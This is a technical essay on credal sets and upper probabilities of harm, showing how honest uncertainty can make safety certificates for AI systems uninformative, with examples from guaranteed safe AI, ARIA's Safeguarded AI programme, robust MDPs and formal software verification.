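# When honest uncertainty makes a bound on the probability of harm uninformative

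## Credal sets, upper probabilities and harm certificates

A safety certificate for an AI system is a checkable argument that the probability of harm, relative to a stated mathematical model of the world, is below a stated number. Aircraft and nuclear power plants already need rigorous safety evidence before they may operate. An AI system that acts in an open environment is harder to certify, partly because nobody knows the right probabilities to use in the argument. One response is to prove the bound for a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set has to be large enough to include the true distribution, but enlarging it can only leave the bound unchanged or weaken it. In the extreme case, the certificate shows only that the probability of harm is at most one, which is true of any probability.

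### Sets of distributions

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions, all of which its author treats as possible descriptions of the world. The *upper probability* of an event is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *lower probability* is the lowest. For a credal set $K$ and an event $H$,

$$\overline{P}(H)=\sup_{P\in K}P(H),\qquad \underline{P}(H)=\inf_{P\in K}P(H).$$

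Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) use these definitions in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* and credit the underlying theory to Peter Walley's 1991 work. The name "credal set" became standard later. The definitions use a supremum and infimum because some sets have no member with the highest or lowest probability of harm. For example, if $K$ contains every distribution that gives harm a probability strictly below 0.01, the upper probability is 0.01 even though no member reaches it.

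Suppose a hospital wants to run a delivery robot for a month, and the possible outcomes are no harm, minor harm and serious harm. Its engineers can describe three conditions the robot might face, but they have no basis for saying how likely each one is. Later, somebody points out a fourth condition, a failed sensor.

| | No harm | Minor harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
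| Crowded corridors | 0.970 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Worn brakes | 0.985 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| **Lower to upper, three conditions** | 0.970 to 0.990 | 0.009 to 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| Failed sensor | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| **Lower to upper, all four** | 0.900 to 0.990 | 0.009 to 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.080 |

The lower and upper probabilities together form the *envelope* of the set. Unlike ordinary probabilities, upper probabilities are not additive. With three conditions, the upper probability of any harm is 0.030, which occurs in crowded corridors, but the upper probabilities of minor and serious harm sum to 0.033 because no single condition is the worst for both. A certificate that adds up separate worst cases therefore overstates the risk.

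Suppose the hospital permits the robot to run only if the upper probability of serious harm is no greater than a *threshold* of 0.01. With three conditions in the set, the upper probability is 0.005 and the robot passes. Adding the failed sensor to the set raises the upper probability to 0.080 and the robot fails, although nothing about the robot has changed.

Adding a mixture of distributions already in the credal set does not change the envelope. For example, a half-and-half mixture of ordinary traffic and crowded corridors puts the probability of serious harm at 0.0015, which is already inside the envelope. Edalat and colleagues use this property for credal sets shaped like polytopes (many-dimensional polygons). The corners alone determine the interval, so a set with infinitely many members can be as easy to bound as a handful. But this also means that one extreme corner fixes the upper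 probability, however many other distributions in the set give a lower probability of harm.

One set is *wider* than another if it includes all of the other's distributions and more. If the hospital widens its set to include a distribution on which serious harm is certain, the upper probability is one, which is a *vacuous bound*. If the set also includes a distribution on which serious harm is impossible, the interval runs from zero to one and excludes no probability. A bound can be useless without being vacuous. If every robot on the market has an upper probability of 0.080 under the same credal set, that bound doesn't help the hospital choose one. An *informative bound* is low enough to separate acceptable systems or actions from unacceptable ones. A *sound bound* is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

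The Bayesian approach puts weights on the conditions and gives a very different answer. With equal weights on the first three conditions, the average probability of serious harm is about 0.0027. Giving the failed sensor a weight of 1 per cent raises the average to about 0.0034, which is still below the threshold, so the robot passes. But this result depends on someone having chosen 1 per cent, and the robot would fail with any weight above roughly 9.5 per cent. If the engineers have grounds for a weight, they should use it. If they have none, they face *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty with no probabilities attached. A credal set represents this kind of uncertainty without requiring them to invent a weight.

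### World model, specification, verifier

The most developed proposal for certifying AI systems in this way is "guaranteed safe AI", set out in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that testing alone isn't enough to show that a system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also relies on the assumption that the inputs in use will resemble those in the test, and powerful AI is likely to change the circumstances in which people use it.

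Their design has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is an algorithm that produces a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof that anyone can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, a verifier can only establish facts about the system's inputs and outputs, not whether those outputs lead to harm.

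*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, had already given an example specification. It requires the probability that anyone comes to harm when the AI controller acts, but would have been unharmed had the controller done nothing, to be below $10^{-4}$.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would give. On their scale for verifiers, which runs from 0 to 10, level 9 is a sound bound in the sense defined above. For a formal proof, they say the probability of failure is zero, but only "relative to the world model". They work through one simple case in which the model may be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its specification over $n$ steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step. Then the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability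 at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a thousand steps, that is about 0.37, so even with a perfect proof the upper bound on the probability of failure is about 0.63. At ten thousand steps, the upper bound is above 0.9999. This is a favorable case, because it assumes that somebody knows $\epsilon$.

### The formal definition

An appendix to the paper makes the design exact. Let $A$ be the set of actions, $S$ the set of world states and $O$ the set of observations. A *policy* $\pi$, the mathematical stand-in for the AI system, takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model is a function

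$$m : S\times A \to \mathcal{P}\big(\Delta(O\times S)\big).$$

Here $\Delta(O\times S)$ is the collection of all probability distributions over the next observation and state, and $\mathcal{P}$ denotes the power set, the collection of all subsets. So the model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of such distributions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this covers both the ordinary case of a single precise distribution and the case where the model returns a credal set.

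One reason they want the second option is that many world models will have to include people, and it may be impossible to model human behaviour both accurately and in a way an auditor can understand. They suggest *nondeterminism*, in which the model lists a set of ways each person might behave, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must establish safety for every one. The modeller then doesn't need to predict what people will do, but the list must include everything they might do.

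The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. We take this number to be the probability of harm. The verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates it from the same pair and returns a subset of $[0,1]$. A guaranteed-safe system is a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi\rangle$ for which the verifier's output lies in "some permissible set", which the paper does not specify. Given a threshold $\tau$, the natural choice is to permit outputs contained in $[0,\tau]$.

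These definitions allow the output to be the whole interval $[0,1]$. For example, suppose an action has two possible next states, "harmed" and "unharmed", ignoring observations. A modeller who knows nothing about the action's effects returns every distribution over the two states. These distributions include every harm probability from 0 to 1, so a verifier that correctly reports the range of possible values must return $[0,1]$.

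$\psi$ has to be a single number even when the model returns sets, so whoever writes the specification must decide how to turn a set into a number. The cautious choice is the upper probability, but then the verifier returns exactly 1 and the hospital is no better off.

A verifier can also return the whole interval $[0,1]$ because it hasn't yet done enough computation. Dalrymple and colleagues allow verifiers that run indefinitely and keep refining their estimates. (Their printed condition has the output sets growing over time instead of shrinking, presumably a slip.) Such a verifier would start from $[0,1]$, since every value is possible before it has computed anything. More computing time fixes this problem, but it doesn't help when the world model is too wide.

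The paper's informal definition favours wide sets. It requires the world model to cover all future effects of the system that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them conservatively, which means allowing for more than could really happen. The requirement that some output be permissible favours narrower sets. The definition doesn't establish that any single world model can meet both requirements, because that depends on the world and on how much people know about it.

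Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. One of their replies is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the strength of the guarantee reflects the reliability of the model. That's right, but it concedes the problem, because if the model is unreliable enough, the guarantee has no strength. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would be evidence that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But the certifier needs a model that people can audit, and a capable planner might rely on one that people can't audit. Their most persuasive reply is that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

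### ARIA's programme

The founding thesis comes from Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. In its 2024 form, the programme centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed safety limits. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, would help write the world model and search for proofs, and a small, formally verified program would check the proofs. Dalrymple asked for a guarantee that, for *every* initial condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most $p$ per cent. This is in effect a bound on the upper probability over a set of distributions, one for each initial condition.

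Dalrymple also wanted a single mathematical structure for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and one candidate the thesis cites is convex sets of distributions, or credal sets. Such sets might stay reasonably narrow in the proposed applications. A suitable area had to be "known in principle", with a scientific consensus and adequate measurements, and "predictable in principle", so that small initial differences do not overwhelm the forecast. Balancing an electricity grid was one suggestion. These criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they exclude the areas where honest ignorance is greatest.

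ARIA has since stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the needed skills without one. The second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), is by Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as programme director. It moves £18 million from that machine-learning work to tools for modelling and proof. It also drops the focus on a gatekeeper for frontier AI, because timely international agreement on one has become less likely, and turns to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the budget is £59 million, of which £22 million goes to eight cybersecurity projects, and a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications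 (software that controls physical processes) will not go ahead. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The mathematical aim has not changed through all this. Ammann still calls for a framework that covers "both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty" and still describes specifications as upper bounds on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Ammann wants the tools to handle ordinary probabilistic models first and then imprecise ones, the family that includes credal sets. The theory teams on ARIA's *Funded projects* page are tasked with representing different sources of uncertainty and soundly over-approximating many kinds of application.

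None of the stated reasons for the change concerns uninformative bounds. Still, starting with software probably postpones the problem, since much of what a program does follows from its code and the hardware it runs on. The problem should return in epidemiology or climate, where Ammann expects to need richer representations of uncertainty. He suggests that verifiers there might have to check models for consistency instead of correctness.

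### False bounds and empty bounds

A certificate built on a credal set can fail by being false. Say the hospital certified its robot on three conditions, and the sensor has in fact failed. The certificate puts serious harm at 0.005 or less, and the true figure is 0.080, sixteen times as high. Every step of the proof is valid. The proof checker can't catch the error, because it checks the argument relative to a world model that has no failed sensor in it. Dalrymple's plan included run-time monitoring, which compares incoming data with the model and might notice the discrepancy, though for rare and serious harms the first telling observation may be the accident. (A set that omits the truth can still yield a sound bound, by luck. If the true probability is 0.004, the figure of 0.005 holds.)

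A certificate can also fail by being uninformative. If the set includes every conceivable condition, the bound is sound but permits almost nothing. Dalrymple's example specification counts only harm that would not have occurred had the AI done nothing, so a controller that does nothing has an upper probability of exactly zero under any world model. If a gate requires a bound of $10^{-4}$ and the set reflects total ignorance about the effects of action, only inaction will pass, and even very safe systems that act will be rejected.

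The false bound is more dangerous than the empty one, because anyone who reads the number can see that an empty bound is empty. An empty bound is also easy to turn into a false one. A developer whose robot fails with a bound of 0.080 can delete the failed sensor from the credal set, run the verifier again and hand over a valid proof of a 0.005 bound. A low bound is therefore weak evidence of safety until the reader knows what the set leaves out and why. An *honest credal set* excludes a distribution only when evidence or a stated assumption supports the exclusion. This standard needs a more exact statement before anyone can apply it.

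Can one certificate have both a credal set that is honest in this sense and an upper probability of harm below the threshold?

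## How an upper probability of harm rises as the credal set widens

Whether the bound becomes uninformative depends on how fast the upper probability of harm rises as the author adds distributions to the credal set. Part of the increase comes from ignorance, and an honest author has to accept it. Part can also come from how the verifier calculates the bound, and more computing or a better description of the problem can remove that part.

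### Adding distributions

Suppose a credal set $K'$ is wider than $K$. Whichever distribution in $K$ gives harm its highest probability is also in $K'$, so the maximum over $K'$ is at least as high:

$$K\subseteq K' \;\Rightarrow\; \overline{P}_{K}(H)\le \overline{P}_{K'}(H).$$

If $K$ has no worst member, the same argument works with the supremum. Adding a distribution to $K$ raises the upper probability of harm only if that distribution gives harm a probability above the current bound. The hospital's bound on serious harm is now 0.080, so adding a distribution for a wet floor that gives serious harm a probability of 0.030 would leave it unchanged.

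For a given robot and task, an exact bound on the probability of harm falls only when someone removes distributions from the credal set, so adding distributions cannot make a failing certificate pass.

### Rare harms

Engineers often have one model that they mostly trust and a suspicion that it leaves something out. Let $P$ be the model and $p$ the probability of harm it gives. They can keep a share $1-\epsilon$ of the probability where the model puts it and allow the remaining share $\epsilon$ to fall anywhere. Statisticians call this a contamination model:

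$$K_\epsilon=\{(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon Q \;:\; Q \text{ any distribution}\}.$$

The worst $Q$ makes harm certain and the best makes it impossible, so

$$\overline{P}(H)=(1-\epsilon)p+\epsilon,\qquad \underline{P}(H)=(1-\epsilon)p.$$

The gap between the two is always $\epsilon$, whatever $p$ is. At $\epsilon=1$ the set contains every distribution and the bound is one. Here is what a doubt of one per cent does to four events:

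| Probability in the model | Upper probability with $\epsilon=0.01$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 1.01 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 1.99 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.010099 | about 101 times |
| 0.000001 | 0.010001 | about 10,000 times |

Doubt about the model hardly affects the bound for an event as likely as not, but it makes up almost the entire bound for a one-in-a-million harm. Reducing the modelled probability of harm a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.000001, lowers the bound by less than one per cent. This is a particular problem for safety certificates, because the harms they cover are supposed to be rare.

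The bound is always at least $\epsilon$. To meet a threshold $\tau$, the engineers need $\epsilon\le(\tau-p)/(1-p)$, which is at most $\tau$. Dalrymple's example specification uses a threshold of $10^{-4}$. To meet it, the engineers can leave open at most one ten-thousandth of the probability, even if their model gives harm a probability of zero.

The upper probability is high because distributions in the set can put the whole share $\epsilon$ on harm. A set that limits the model's relative error gives a much lower bound. If the engineers could show that no outcome is more than twice as likely as it is in the model, the upper probability would be at most $2p$, or 0.000002 for the one-in-a-million harm. But they would need evidence about the relative error on very rare outcomes, which is hard to get. Such a set also gives probability zero to everything that has probability zero in the model,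 so it can't cover a harm the engineers forgot to include.

### Long runs

Now let the system act repeatedly. Suppose that after every harm-free history, the probability of harm at the next step is at most $u$. The system then gets through each step unharmed with probability at least $1-u$, and through $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-u)^n$. So

$$\overline{P}(\text{harm within } n \text{ steps})\le 1-(1-u)^n.$$

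The steps don't have to be independent, because the bound $u$ holds whatever has happened before. If the credal set allows a harm probability of exactly $u$ at every step, the two sides are equal.

With $u=0.001$, the bound is about 0.10 after 100 steps, 0.63 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 5,000. If each step is one delivery, a robot with a respectable bound per delivery has an almost vacuous bound for the year. While $nu$ is small, the bound is roughly $nu$, so keeping a run of 1,000 steps below 0.01 requires a per-step bound of about 0.00001. (Or a shorter run.)

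The $(1-\epsilon)^n$ calculation from Dalrymple and colleagues is the special case in which harm is impossible in the model ($p=0$) and a doubt of $\epsilon$ contaminates every step. If the modelled probability of harm at each step is $p>0$, the probability of avoiding harm over all $n$ steps is at least $(1-\epsilon)^n(1-p)^n$, so doubt and modelled risk both compound.

This treats the doubt as new at every step, but often the doubt is about a single fact, such as whether the model left out the failed sensor. Running the robot for longer doesn't create another chance to have left it out, so the contamination applies once, to the run as a whole. Either set could be described as "a one-in-a-thousand doubt about the model". With a modelled risk of 0.000001 per step, a doubt of 0.001 and 5,000 steps, the upper probability is about 0.993 if the doubt recurs at each step and about 0.006 if it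 applies once.

Which set is right depends on whether new ways of being wrong can appear during the run, and sometimes they can. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, and a million safe miles driven beforehand would not reflect that change.

Treating an unknown as fixed doesn't always lower the bound, though. If the harm rate per step is constant but could be anywhere between 0 and 0.001, the bound after 5,000 steps is still 0.99, because the rate could be 0.001.

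### One unknown or two

A coin of unknown bias shows when it does help. Suppose harm occurs if two tosses come out differently, and the tosses are independent given the bias. For the hospital robot, the tosses might represent two drive wheels from the same batch on a wet floor. The robot runs straight if both wheels grip or both slip, and swerves if only one grips.

If two tosses of a coin have the same probability $\theta$ of heads, the probability that they differ is $2\theta(1-\theta)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $\theta=0.5$. If each toss can have its own bias, the probability is $\theta_1(1-\theta_2)+(1-\theta_1)\theta_2$, which equals 1 when $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$. So if a verifier drops the constraint that both tosses have the same bias, its upper bound rises from 0.5 to 1, which is vacuous.

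The vacuous bound relies on a coin that always lands heads on one toss and never on the other. Letting the constant harm rate vary between steps did not raise the bound, because 0.001 was the worst value at every step. Ignoring the fact that two unknowns are equal raises the bound only when their worst values differ.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, study how to avoid losing this information when a large model is built from small ones. They use a minimal programming language with two sources of uncertainty, a fair coin and a draw from an urn with an unknown proportion of true and false balls. The standard way to interpret such programs is to turn each piece into a convex set of distributions (one that contains all mixtures of its members) and then combine the sets.

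Suppose a fair coin is tossed and a switch is in an unknown position. Harm occurs if the coin lands heads with the switch on, or tails with the switch off. If $q$ is the unknown probability that the switch is on, the probability of harm is $\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)$, which is 0.5 whatever $q$ is. The standard method works out the two branches separately, and in each one the probability of harm can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Combining any value from one branch with any value from the other gives the whole interval from 0 to 1. The method loses the exact answer because it doesn't require $q$ to be the same in both branches.

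Liell-Cock and Staton show that choosing cleverer sets would not fix this. They start from rules that programmers take for granted: two unrelated lines can swap places, an unused line can be deleted, and a line that opens both branches of an "if" can move in front of it. By applying these rules step by step, they turn a program with one shared unknown into a program with two separate ones. In any theory that keeps the rules and does not name the unknowns, the two programs must therefore be equal.

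Their remedy is to name each unknown choice. Two branches that use $a_1$ depend on the same unknown, and a branch that uses $a_2$ depends on a different one. A program with $k$ named yes-or-no choices is then a function from the $2^k$ settings of those choices to ordinary probability distributions. They combine the parts of a program as functions and form a credal set only at the end, by allowing every distribution over the $2^k$ settings.

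They prove that the resulting set always lies inside the one from the standard method. If $f$ and $g$ are two pieces of a program and $R$ converts a piece into convex sets, then

$$R(g\circ f)\subseteq R(g)\circ R(f).$$

An upper probability computed with names is never higher than one computed without them, by the monotonicity above. For the switch, the upper probability is 0.5 with names and 1 without them.

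A smaller credal set doesn't always give a lower upper probability, as the paper's own example shows. A fair coin decides between "red or green" and "red or blue", and an unknown choice then settles which of the two colours comes out. If the same unknown settles both pairs, the credal set is a line running from certain red to an even split of green and blue. If each pair has its own unknown, the set is a region with four corners. In both sets, the upper probability is 1 for red and 0.5 for green and for blue. The bounds differ once some outcomes are worse than others. If green has a badness of 1, red 0.5 and blue 0, the highest expected badness is 0.5 with the shared unknown and 0.75 with separate ones.

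Named unknowns came up at a workshop for the Safeguarded AI programme in March 2024. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) lists them as a tractable direction but leaves open how to implement the names and whether they would bring a practical benefit. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, have since implemented the names in a working language embedded in Haskell. The names a program uses appear in its type, so the compiler can check them. The examples are small (a robot with three positions, a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle), so the practical benefit for a world model of realistic size is still unproven.

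Even with names, the modeller has to decide what "the same unknown" means. If a program draws from the name $a_1$ twice in a row, the second draw could repeat the first result, or it could be a fresh toss with the same bias. Liell-Cock and Staton's compiler rejects such a program as ambiguous. That seems right, because the upper probability that two tosses differ depends on the interpretation. It is 0 if the second repeats the first, 0.5 if it is a fresh toss of the same coin, and 1 if the coins are unrelated.

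### Rectangular sets

The same problem has a longer history in the study of sequential decisions. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models a system that moves between states. In each state the policy picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A *robust* MDP has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of known ones, and the calculation uses the worst of them. Researchers often picture an opponent, "nature", who picks from the set to do the most damage.

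Most of the field assumes that the set is *rectangular*. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines this as a set that is a product of separate sets, one for each state:

$$\mathcal{P}=\times_{s\in S}\,\mathcal{P}_s .$$

The transition probabilities out of one state can then vary independently of those out of any other state. A stricter version requires this independence for every state-action pair.

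The name comes from plotting the bias of one toss against the bias of the other. If there is only one coin, the possible points lie on the diagonal of a square. The smallest rectangle that contains the diagonal is the whole square, which includes the two corners where the tosses are certain to differ.

People accept the extra corners because they make the problem solvable. With a rectangular set, a computer can find the worst case one state at a time, and repeated passes over the states converge quickly on the worst-case value. Grand-Clément shows that without this structure, even checking whether a fixed policy's worst case falls below a given number can be NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known and most experts doubt one exists. The proof encodes a known hard problem, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in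 Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating the answer is also NP-hard, and that rectangularity by state and action can make policies overly conservative. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), people commonly treat each state and action separately because of this hardness, although the uncertainties within a state are often correlated.

The rectangle is exactly right when the true model can change within the original set at every step, depending on the current state. Grand-Clément proves that, in this case, any policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst case over the original set as over the smallest rectangular set containing it. If the model can also depend on the action, the rectangle has to be the stricter kind. The extra corners are therefore real possibilities if conditions can shift from step to step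 and state to state, but artefacts if the unknown is a fixed fact.

Fixed facts can be learned, but a calculation in which nature chooses again at every step leaves out that learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but nobody knows which is which. If the facts are fixed and the bad state is a harm that the system survives, a policy can pick at random once, see the result and choose correctly from then on. Its probability of ever reaching the bad state is 0.5, however long the run. If nature chooses again each time, every choice is a new guess, and the probability of reaching the bad state within ten choices is about 0.999. The set is already rectangular in this example, so the whole increase comes from letting nature choose again at each step.

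*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) presents a method intended to account for unknown quantities that transition probabilities share. Its running example is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. A command gets through with probability $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$. The weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known and depend on the rover's position, while the channel reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are unknown but the same everywhere. The usual method estimates a separate confidence interval for each transition probability. The paper's method turns each interval into a constraint on the two reliabilities and keeps only the pairs that satisfy every constraint.

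Suppose one position depends only on the first channel, and its success probability, estimated from data, is between 0.90 and 0.94. Another depends only on the second channel, and its probability is between 0.80 and 0.86. A third position, which the rover has never visited, weights the channels equally. The usual method gives the third position an interval from 0 to 1 because it has no data there. Using the shared reliabilities narrows the interval to 0.85 to 0.90.

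The resulting set isn't rectangular, so the problem is again hard to solve. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enclose the set in a series of simpler ones. All of these give sound bounds at the chosen confidence level, but the tighter ones take longer to solve. On established benchmarks, their estimates were substantially tighter than those of the interval method.

Ignoring the shared structure sometimes leaves the bound unchanged. Grand-Clément describes models in which a few unknown distributions, mixed in known proportions, produce all the transitions. If the reward (or the harm) at each step depends only on the current state and action, the worst case over such a set equals the worst case over its rectangular enlargement. As with the constant harm rate, the same choice of the unknown distributions is worst in every state, so letting the choice vary between states does not make the worst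 case any worse.

### Width from ignorance and width from calculation

Both kinds of width can occur in the same problem. Suppose we know the coin's bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and harm again occurs if two independent tosses differ.

| What the calculation takes into account | Upper probability that the tosses differ |
|---|---|
| One bias, the same for both tosses | 0.50 |
| A separate bias for each toss | 0.52 |
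| Only a range for each of the four results | 0.68 |

The last row comes from interval arithmetic, a quick way to multiply uncertain quantities. Each of the four results (heads-heads, heads-tails and so on) has a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. If the calculation keeps only these ranges, the two matching results can have a probability of 0.16 each, which leaves 0.68 for the results that differ. But no two independent coins with biases in the stated range can produce those numbers. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes this problem in models whose state has several components, where each range is correct but the ranges together admit spurious distributions and can make the bound too pessimistic.

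The step from 0.50 to 0.52 is an error of calculation if the engineers know that there is one coin. If they don't know, the step reflects honest ignorance, and 0.52 is the right answer. Such ignorance doesn't justify the step from 0.52 to 0.68, provided the tosses really are independent.

Whether failures are independent can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail with probability at most $1/n$, and their failures are independent, both fail with probability at most $1/n^2$. For two sensors with a failure rate of 0.001, that is one in a million. If the engineers know only the separate rates, they can't exclude a common cause, such as a power cut, that disables both sensors. The upper probability is then 0.001, a thousand times higher. Improving the verifier won't lower it, because nobody has established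 whether the sensors fail independently.

One can check a bound by asking whether the distribution that produces it is a defensible description of the world. A distribution in which two sensors share a power supply is easy to defend, but one in which a single coin always lands heads and then never does is not. A bound that depends on an indefensible distribution is a reason to recheck the calculation.

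Narrowing the set again can take a lot of computation. For $k$ named yes-or-no unknowns, Liell-Cock and Staton's exact method examines $2^k$ extreme cases, which is about a million for twenty unknowns. Their interval method needs only one pass and gives sound bounds, but those bounds may be loose. A certifier short of computing time may reasonably accept some extra width. The set can also become too narrow. If dust slowly degrades one of the rover's channels, a set that assumes one fixed reliability leaves out the truth, and its tighter bound may be false.

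## The limiting case: worst-case verification without probabilities

The widest possible credal set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. An author who can't justify excluding any distribution has to use this set. The upper probability of harm can then only be zero or one.

### Zero or one

Let $\Omega$ be the set of possible outcomes, $H\subseteq\Omega$ the harmful ones and $\Delta(\Omega)$ the set of all distributions over $\Omega$. Then

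$$\overline{P}(H)=\sup_{P\in\Delta(\Omega)}P(H)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } H\neq\emptyset,\\ 0 & \text{if } H=\emptyset.\end{cases}$$

To prove this, suppose some outcome $\omega$ is harmful. The set contains the distribution that puts all its weight on $\omega$, and that distribution gives harm a probability of 1, so the upper probability is 1. If no outcome is harmful, every distribution gives harm a probability of 0, so the upper probability is 0.

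By the same argument, the lower probability is 0 unless every outcome is harmful. When harm and safety are both possible, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

Excluding the extreme distributions doesn't lower the bound. Suppose the author requires every outcome to have some positive probability. Then no distribution in the set makes harm certain, but some give it a probability of 0.99, others 0.9999, and so on arbitrarily close to 1, so the supremum is still 1. To get a bound below 1, the author has to commit to a number, such as the share $\epsilon$ in the contamination model.

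With this set, the threshold hardly matters. A hospital that tolerates a probability of harm of 0.5 and one that tolerates $10^{-4}$ would approve the same robots, namely those that cannot cause harm. Approval therefore depends on the list of possible outcomes, which is itself an assumption. A modeller who wrongly leaves serious harm off the list gets a false bound of zero.

### From outcomes to paths

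Now let the system take many steps through a finite number of states. For each state and action, the model lists the states that could come next and allows every distribution over them. Suppose for the moment that the policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action after the same history. The upper probability of ever reaching a harmful state is 1 if some path leads from the start to harm, and 0 if none does.

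To see why, suppose there is such a path. At each step, the credal set contains a distribution that makes the next state on the path certain. If the system follows these distributions, it reaches harm along the path with probability 1. If there is no such path, no choice of distributions can give a harmful state positive probability.

Without probabilities, verification becomes a search problem, the classical form of what computer scientists call *model checking*. The verifier treats every open choice as if an adversary made it. The search begins with the starting state, adds every state that could follow, and continues until it finds nothing new. If it finds a harmful state, the path there is a counterexample that engineers can inspect. If it doesn't, the collected states serve as the certificate. Anyone can check that they include the starting state, that no transition leads out of them,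 and that none is harmful. A set with the first two properties is an *invariant*.

Suppose the hospital robot can be in the corridor, on a landing or at the bottom of a stairwell, and that falling down the stairs counts as serious harm. It can roll from the corridor to the landing, where a wheel can slip and send it down the stairs. The search finds that path, so the bound is 1, even if wheels almost never slip. If the hospital installs a rail that the robot cannot get past, the corridor and the landing form an invariant with no harmful state in it, and the bound is 0. Neither bound requires an estimate of how often the robot visits the landing or how slippery the floor is. The bound also stays at 0 however long the robot runs, because there is no risk at any step to accumulate.

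The drawback of model checking is that it ignores how likely each path is. A path that requires twenty unlucky events in a row counts as much as one that requires a single common mistake.

A policy that makes random choices is an exception to the rule of zero or one. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between two corridors, and harm is possible in only one of them, the upper probability of harm on a single trip is 0.5. This is because the coin's probabilities are known, even though the credal set leaves the world's behaviour open.

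### Software that cannot crash

Some software of practical interest can reach a bound of zero. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how the model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

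The starting point was OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to open-source code in search of crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes whatever input it receives to the library. Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these entry points, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. One proof establishes that one compiled test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB. The limits of that statement are quite specific:

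| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Program | One test program built from the library | Other ways of calling the library |
| Input | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Failure | Crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers wrote into the code) | Wrong answers from a program that exits normally |
| Machine | A single-threaded static binary on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed memory budget | Other processors, multiple threads, faulty hardware |

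These proofs assume nothing about the input except that it is under 64 MB, so they hold for typical files, random noise and files an attacker designed to break the program. In the terms used here, the credal set contains every distribution over those inputs, and the upper probability of a crash is exactly zero relative to the model. Testing can't establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

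Where Claude patched bugs, the proof covers only the patched program, so a user who still runs the old version has no guarantee. Claude could not prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications. The true upper probability for each of those is still either 0 or 1, but nobody knows which, because a failed proof attempt isn't a counterexample. Until somebody finds a proof or a crash, the sound answer is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

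Security against an eavesdropper is a slightly different case. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, such as the secrecy of the handshake that opens a conversation. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in the language Lean, and Lean's checker verified them. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to audit and trust, roughly one for every 250 lines of proof. A mistake in those lines could make the result false in practice even if every proof is valid.

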